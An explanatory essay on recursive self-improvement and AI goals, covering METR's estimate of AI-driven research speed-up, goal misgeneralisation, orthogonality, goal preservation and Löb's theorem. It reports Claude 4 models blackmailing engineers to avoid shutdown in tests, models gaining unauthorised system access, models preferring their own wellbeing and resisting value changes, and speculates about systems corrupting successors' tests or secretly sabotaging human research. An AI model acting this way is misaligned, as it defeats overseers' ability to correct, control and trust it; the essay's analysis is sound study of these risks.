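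Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

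Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thought that other non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its forecasts.

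Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided computing power between safety and capabilities, the company also dropped that planned check.

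Even the public figures can be interpreted in several ways. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One explanation is that earlier Claude models were better than their recorded scores, which would make Anthropic's recent gains look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out this explanation. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

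A factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses the threshold if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

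Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from two, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall progress.

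Doubling the speed of progress would be strong evidence of feedback, but it wouldn't show that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson examines each step of the feedback loop separately. METR's findings made him much more confident that more capable AI supplies more research labour, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have added a lot of labour.

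Davidson changed his mind less about whether labour alone can drive research. A twofold speed-up counts against the strongest version of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck, but a shortage of computers for experiments could still slow progress later. He also thinks the recent acceleration happened partly because progress became easier, for example through advances in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Overall, he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon take over AI research, and moderately more likely that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

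### What is the "self" that improves?

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People still choose most of the goals, and at Anthropic human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck. Whether this is "self-improvement" is therefore debatable.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automatic improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement about what counts as better. Automatic checks provide one in coding and mathematics, but Salvaggio argues that progress there doesn't imply progress in the other abilities a system would need to direct its own improvement. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker,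 because copies of the same model may keep returning to the same ideas.

His main evidence is a 2026 study that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents could build the software but did badly at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

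This is compatible with Anthropic's results. In the supervision experiment, people had already chosen the question and defined a score that the agents could try to raise. For the NeurIPS questions, agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would provide an answer. A system can be far better than people at the first kind of work and still be poor at the second.

Salvaggio's objection is strongest against a loop without people. It is weaker against the evidence for feedback, because researchers still supply the new ideas today and experiments show whether those ideas work. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress before it had good research judgement. But the NeurIPS study suggests that scores on well-specified tasks, including METR's, may overstate how close AI is to running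 a research programme.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

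Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research and eventually run whole projects. They disagreed much more about how fast this would happen and how far it would go. In sixteen interviews, researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and in eleven they raised limits on computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

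People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. Both groups had explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and regularly discussed the subject at work. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate, and believers may be more likely to join them.

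The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about one in seven took part, and found ten participants through personal contacts and referrals. The interviews also came before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds about timing since then. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

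## What goals would such a system have?

Developers train a neural network by rewarding its behaviour, and can't write a goal into it directly in code. Several different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, in which case the rewards don't favour one over another. The difference shows up later, in situations where those goals lead to different actions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

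CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there competently. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

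In training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the agent exactly the same rewards. The agent kept its skill at dodging enemies but used it for a goal that nobody had intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If it had died or got stuck on the way, the problem would have been a lack of capability.

Test scores can hide this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way picked up the coin in 59% of the levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The first agent could have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had any interest in coins.

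More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins at random in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue them anywhere. That fix was easy to find because the researchers already knew which two goals they had to distinguish. Nobody has a complete list of the goals that might explain a language model's good behaviour, and some situations that would distinguish them, such as a real opportunity to take control from people, are hard to recreate in training.

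Something similar has happened with language models. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that mostly talked to users, but it didn't determine how a model would act when it could send emails by itself. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. The parallel with CoinRun is loose, since nobody has identified a single wrong goal behind the blackmail.

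Outside fiction, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, during security tests for which their developers had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Can any goal go with high intelligence?

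These failures would matter less if a sufficiently intelligent system corrected its own goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that this is not guaranteed. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so getting better at searching doesn't by itself change the goal. A superintelligence could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. This seems absurd partly because the only intelligent minds people know are human, and human minds are a small cluster among the possible ones. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose urgent goal was to be stupid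 might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact about morality and have no desire to act on any of them. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on this. Even if moral beliefs could produce desires, the thesis would hold as long as a system could have some other desire strong enough to override them.

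He also distinguishes intelligence from full rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. So even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a system could become very powerful without being fully rational.

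### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Many people expect greater intelligence to bring better values. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects this view but takes it seriously. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so a system without the second ability would also be worse at solving problems in general. If so, a superintelligence would be likely, though not certain, to have good values.

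Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the case for AI risk combines two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater and includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a system has been given.

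Müller and Cannon use Go to show the difference between a harmless system and a dangerous one. Today's Go programs play better than any person but can't consider anything beyond the board, so they threaten nobody. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if it is switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so far beyond the game would fail to notice that some things matter more than winning.

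Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a system could consider the question but would need a standard for answering it. If a system that wants only to make paperclips asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will judge by the number of paperclips, which in most situations favours keeping its current goal. If Häggström is right, both premises can use the instrumental sense of intelligence, and the argument is valid. Dung adds that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but leaves room for a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without any motive to follow them.

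This reply works best for a system with one clear final goal. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they are confused about what those goals are. A neural network with several conflicting tendencies might resemble a person in this way, so reflection could change its behaviour, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström also concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

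Häggström argues that morality would constrain every superintelligence only if three contested claims were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. They were split on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate people, with 41% leaning towards this view and 45% against.

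Even a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation might not protect anyone. Dung points out that the link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A system could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without disproving the link, because philosophers who accept it can conclude that the system's moral judgement wasn't sincere.

A perfectly moral system wouldn't necessarily preserve humanity either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel far more pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate that position.

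### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a real system is to have dangerous goals. Bostrom noted that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that readers of the orthogonality thesis often mistake a claim about which goals are possible for a claim about which are likely. In a small poll it reports, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When a second poll used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The confusion matters because most imaginable goals leave no place for people, so disaster would be almost certain if a superintelligence's goal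 were drawn at random from all of them.

Training makes some goals more likely than others. Even the CoinRun agent's mistaken goal was closely related to the intended one, since it ran to where the coins used to be. But a similarly small error may be fatal in a much more powerful system. The likelihood of dangerous goals therefore depends on how developers build the system and how closely its goals match what they intended.

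Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the goals to be strange by default. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a desire to spread their genes, and people now satisfy that taste with calorie-free sweeteners. Training might likewise produce desires that merely coincided with reward in the past, and a superintelligence would have many new ways to satisfy them. The comparison has limits because developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, choose the training material and test a system before releasing it, though imperfectly.

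Other researchers expect AI systems to inherit roughly human values, because language models first learn from human writing. Anthropic's "persona selection model" is a theory of why current training tends to produce AI that behaves like people. On this view, the first stage of training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training strengthens one of them. This doesn't guarantee good values, because human writing includes villains as well as kind people. More reinforcement learning could also take a system further from its human starting point.

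In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that most current language models are fairly well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those that a typical person would reach. But he is still very worried about future systems.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a system's goals will be whatever its designers build in. He regards the desire to dominate as a product of human evolution rather than of intelligence. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system with a fixed component that scores how undesirable a situation is. Training could not alter this component, and the system would plan actions to keep the score low. This would give designers more direct control than they have over the leading language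 models, which don't work this way. But the fixed component would still depend on learned perception to recognise, for example, that a plan would hurt someone.

### What do present models prefer?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

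They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. Under their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by an amount equal to the square root in the formula, it is about 84%. The closer these predictions come to a model's real answers, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with a consistent set of values.

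Larger models gave more consistent answers. Preferences are inconsistent if a model chooses x over y and y over z, but then z over x. Random answers would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. They also tended to act on the measured preferences. They named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time when asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire.

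Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly. GPT-4o also rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Many models showed a moderate preference for outcomes in which AI systems like themselves multiplied. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, but these findings did not show that models were resisting such changes in practice. Larger models also generally disliked gaining power by coercion.

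The exchange rates between lives are easy to misread. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from one to 10. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them depends on the difference in b divided by a. If a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very large ratio. The rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life therefore summarises GPT-4o's answers to hypothetical questions, and the model would not necessarily apply it in a real decision.

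Other work casts doubt on how stable such preferences are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions, and that prompting a model to adopt a particular viewpoint had erratic effects. Forcing a choice between A and B also prevents a model from answering that two lives matter equally. Averaging over both orders corrects for a fixed bias toward the first option, but not for other effects of wording. Mazeika and colleagues' results are good evidence that large models answer one kind of question consistently, but much weaker evidence that those answers reveal final goals.

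### Can developers instil values?

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training could give Claude better values in situations the training did not cover. They mostly retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested them with fictional opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Sonnet 4 on examples that closely resembled the tests and showed an AI declining to misbehave. They then tried examples less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

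| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own but worked much better when they also explained the reasons. The advice to users was as effective as the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in those conversations never faced a temptation itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step,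 misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The advice also did more to improve behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on situations like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests without a similar improvement elsewhere, which is dangerous because it can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

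In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. But the model did not fully adopt the character it was trained on. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it itself believes, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

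These results support the idea that human writing, including fiction, influences how an AI system behaves, and that developers can use this influence. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because a system that cares about people could get the same scores as one that has only learned how a caring assistant behaves. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that the tests cover a limited set of situations, and that the methods might not work on more capable models and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

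Seven months later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's efforts to understand the internal workings of its models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over to new situations, but only after more obvious methods had failed to. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes a model's behaviour harder to explain.

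AI might help with this work as well. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. It improved results for all ten without making the models less capable. If AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, developers might be able to correct each new system before it helps build the next. But Claude was trying to raise scores on known tests, and Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt shows that a model can improve on a test without becoming much safer elsewhere.

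## Would its goals survive repeated self-improvement?

A self-improving system with good goals would benefit people in the long run only if its successors kept those goals. Many writers expect that a capable system would try to preserve its goals, good or bad, in its successors.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The reference entry *Preference stability* describes a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can foresee that he would commit murders after taking it. He would be content with his new desires afterward, but he judges the pill by the desires he has now. Häggström's imagined paperclip-making system would keep its goal for the same reason.

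The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied this argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A better algorithm would improve its play for the rest of its existence, but a small mistake in rewriting its goal would do damage for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely and state its goal explicitly before changing anything. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot resists even a change that would make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

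Bostrom considers the motive to preserve one's goals more basic than survival in some ways. Software that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing the goal. His argument covers only final goals, and an agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns.

Bostrom also allows exceptions, in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals because other agents have preferences about them, or because it already wants to become, for example, a compassionate agent. It might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro adds that a defeated system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if the alternative is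 destruction. In all these cases, the agent still uses its present goals to decide whether to change them.

Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

### Agents that would corrupt their own goals

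The argument assumes that an agent foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens without these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They compared three kinds of agent:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. It would rewrite its goals so that every outcome gets the highest possible score. A hedonistic chess robot could count every position as a win and stop playing.
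- An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its own later actions. Corrupting its goals makes no difference to its calculations, so it might do so or might not.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect and judges it by its present goals. It makes only changes that don't harm those goals.

Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a chess robot whose goal is to raise an internal counter of games won. The robot could raise the counter without winning any games. If its goal were to win real games, changing the counter would not help.

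The realistic agent is safe only when judged by its own goals. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would resist anyone who tried to correct that goal.

### Requiring a proof before each rewrite

The Gödel machine is a pure example of a system designed to improve itself without damaging its goal. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it a program with two parts. One works on the machine's task, while the other searches for proofs about possible rewrites of that program. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment.

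The machine rewrites itself only after proving that a change made now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. Leaving it alone includes continuing to search for a better change, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small gain it finds. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. Since the proof uses the machine's present measure of utility, the machine would adopt a new goal only if doing so served the old one.

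Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some improvements that would work, along with any whose proofs take too long to find. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being right, and nobody has a complete and correct set for the real world. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests offer no such guarantee, because they don't measure goals.

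### Why a reasoner can't fully trust its equal

A harder problem arises when a system tries to approve a successor that will keep making its own decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed it in 2013, and *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains their work in plainer terms.

Suppose a system acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it tries to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. It needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. But both systems prove things the same way, so this amounts to the first system assuming that whatever it can prove is true.

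Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that accepted this principle for every X could therefore prove anything, including that two and two make five. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true", where X is any claim.

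1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove L, and it can also prove that L has a proof. Together these give it a proof of X.
2. By the principle, anything with a proof is true, so X is true.
3. The system has now shown that if L has a proof, then X is true. But that is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, X is true.

A system can safely trust a successor that reasons with a weaker logic than its own. But if every successor had to use a weaker logic, each generation would lose some mathematical ability, and after a certain number of generations a system could no longer build a successor it could trust.

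Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle, both with strange side effects. In one, each system trusts the next on a condition that never fails, although the system can't prove this. In their example, the system wrongly concludes that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradicts itself. The other method uses an unknown number, k. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. From outside, k can be as large as anyone likes, but it is unclear what k would mean to the agent.

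Other solutions restrict the agent or its surroundings. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver lets the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some agents can approve similar successors if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid this.

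The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities rather than proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self. The paper proves that an agent that plans its response to every possible situation at once has no reason to modify itself, provided that outcomes depend only on its behaviour. But no real agent could plan for every situation at once.

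For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues had to add the assumption that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self will press red, it will press red too. It has then failed to coordinate, and would do better to rewrite how it decides. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches that are a long way from offering much practical advice.

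Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty, so a system would probably have to judge its successor on evidence, as human developers do. The theorem doesn't show that goals will drift. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes bringing back proofs by making self-modifying programs attach one to each change, now that verification methods and language models have improved. This could protect any property that someone can define precisely, but nobody has precisely defined caring about people.

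### Successors that come from training

The formal work mostly treats a goal as something an agent can look up and copy, but a neural network has no such record. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, and that it has to predict its future self like any other part of its environment. *Preference stability* also allows that a less advanced system might want to preserve its goals but be unable to tell which changes would preserve them.

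Training can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

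If each model prepares training data for the next, it could pass on traits that people would miss even if they read all the data. Among models built from the same starting point, this might preserve both good and bad tendencies. A successor trained from scratch with a new design probably wouldn't inherit them this way, so the largest improvements might also be the most likely to keep those tendencies from being passed on.

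Small risks add up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round had an independent 1% chance of changing the system's goals in some important way, the original goals would have a 90% chance of surviving ten rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. The real risk might be much larger or smaller, and it might fall as the systems became better at checking their successors. Kutasov and colleagues found that constitution training had lasting benefits, which is some evidence of persistence, but only within a single model.

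Goals could also change by design. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned system deliberately corrupt every later one. A system that chose the training data, set the rewards and graded the tests would have many opportunities to do this, and wanting to preserve its own goals would give it a motive. The successor might pass every test its developers saw, because the earlier system had designed those tests.

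### Might it refuse to build a successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this difficulty could hold back an intelligence explosion. If human developers have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't control, so does an AI considering building one.

Salib imagines an AI system that was trained to make paperclips and learned to value bending metal into that shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor does better by the original measure, but it is a rival to the first system because it will use up metal without bending any. The first system can't copy its real goal into the successor because that goal is spread over billions of weights it can't interpret. It would run the same risk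 if it retrained itself. It also couldn't count on undoing a mistake because, as Salib notes, a successor with new goals would have reason to keep them.

Whether a system would stop for this reason depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib expects AI to recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can align the result. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to AI systems.

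AI models have had little say in their own improvement so far. AI research at Anthropic has sped up rather than levelled off, but people still choose most of its goals, and the models help because people ask them to. This is poor evidence against Salib's claim about systems that pursue goals of their own. But it does show that his argument offers little protection while developers are in charge, and Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves.

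Even a system acting on its own goals might accept the risk. Suppose it could achieve one unit of its goal without a successor, G units with a successor that shared its goal, and nothing with one that didn't. If q is the chance that the successor shares its goal, building one achieves more on average when qG is greater than one. The chance would have to exceed about 83% if a successor could achieve 20% more, but only 10% if it could achieve ten times as much. Bostrom expects the gain to be enormous for a system that has open-ended goals and could become the first superintelligence. Salib's argument is stronger for systems with modest goals or a strong dislike of risk.

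An AI system loses the benefit of refusing to build a successor if a rival or its own developers would build one anyway. It should then compare the chance that its own successor would share its goals with the chance that somebody else's would. A system that expected to be replaced would have a good reason to help train its replacement and shape the replacement's goals.

Salib thinks AI systems might escape such a race more easily than people do. There may be only a few of them at first, they might show one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. The systems might even cooperate to stop people from building better AI, by planting bugs or corrupting data. That would slow the explosion, but it would also mean that AI systems were secretly sabotaging people's work.

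A system could also run more copies of itself without retraining. But Salib argues that a copy with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" would compete with the original, and he expects such goals to be common because training rewards a system for what it does itself. This inference is uncertain, because a model rewarded for solving users' problems might come to care that the problems are solved, no matter who solves them. Copies could then share a goal, and millions of them could do a great deal of research. Better scaffolding or faster chips would also leave the weights unchanged, although Salib suggests that running much faster could alter a system's priorities.

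AI might also solve alignment before it has to choose. Salib considers this unlikely to happen early, because an aligned AI is only one of many possible capable AIs and so should be harder to find. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably have solved it too. But this reasoning covers only the order of the discoveries, not how far apart they would be. Salib hopes for a pause in which people and AI systems of similar ability both work on the problem. A large workforce of AI researchers could get far ahead of the human ones, and their findings would protect people only if the AI researchers used them to serve human goals rather than their own.

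### What would each outcome mean for people?

If goals survive self-improvement, the first system that can protect its goals matters more than any later one. A system that cared about people would have reason to build successors that cared too, while one that saw people as raw material would pass on that view just as carefully and resist correction. Developers would have to find mistakes in the system's goals while they could still retrain it.

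If a system's goals drift as it improves itself, starting with good goals offers less security. Each version would inherit much from the one before, so its goals wouldn't be random, but nothing would automatically pull them back towards human welfare. Comparing each version only with its predecessor could let through a long series of changes that each looked trivial. Testing every version against the same standard, with tests the system did not write, would make gradual change easier to notice.

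A system that declined to improve itself further would give people time, and it might help persuade them that the next step was dangerous. But it would be stopping to protect its own goals, which might be misaligned, and people would still have to live with it. The pause would last only until the system learned to align a successor with itself, or until someone else built a more capable one.

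## Why would very different goals lead to seeking resources?

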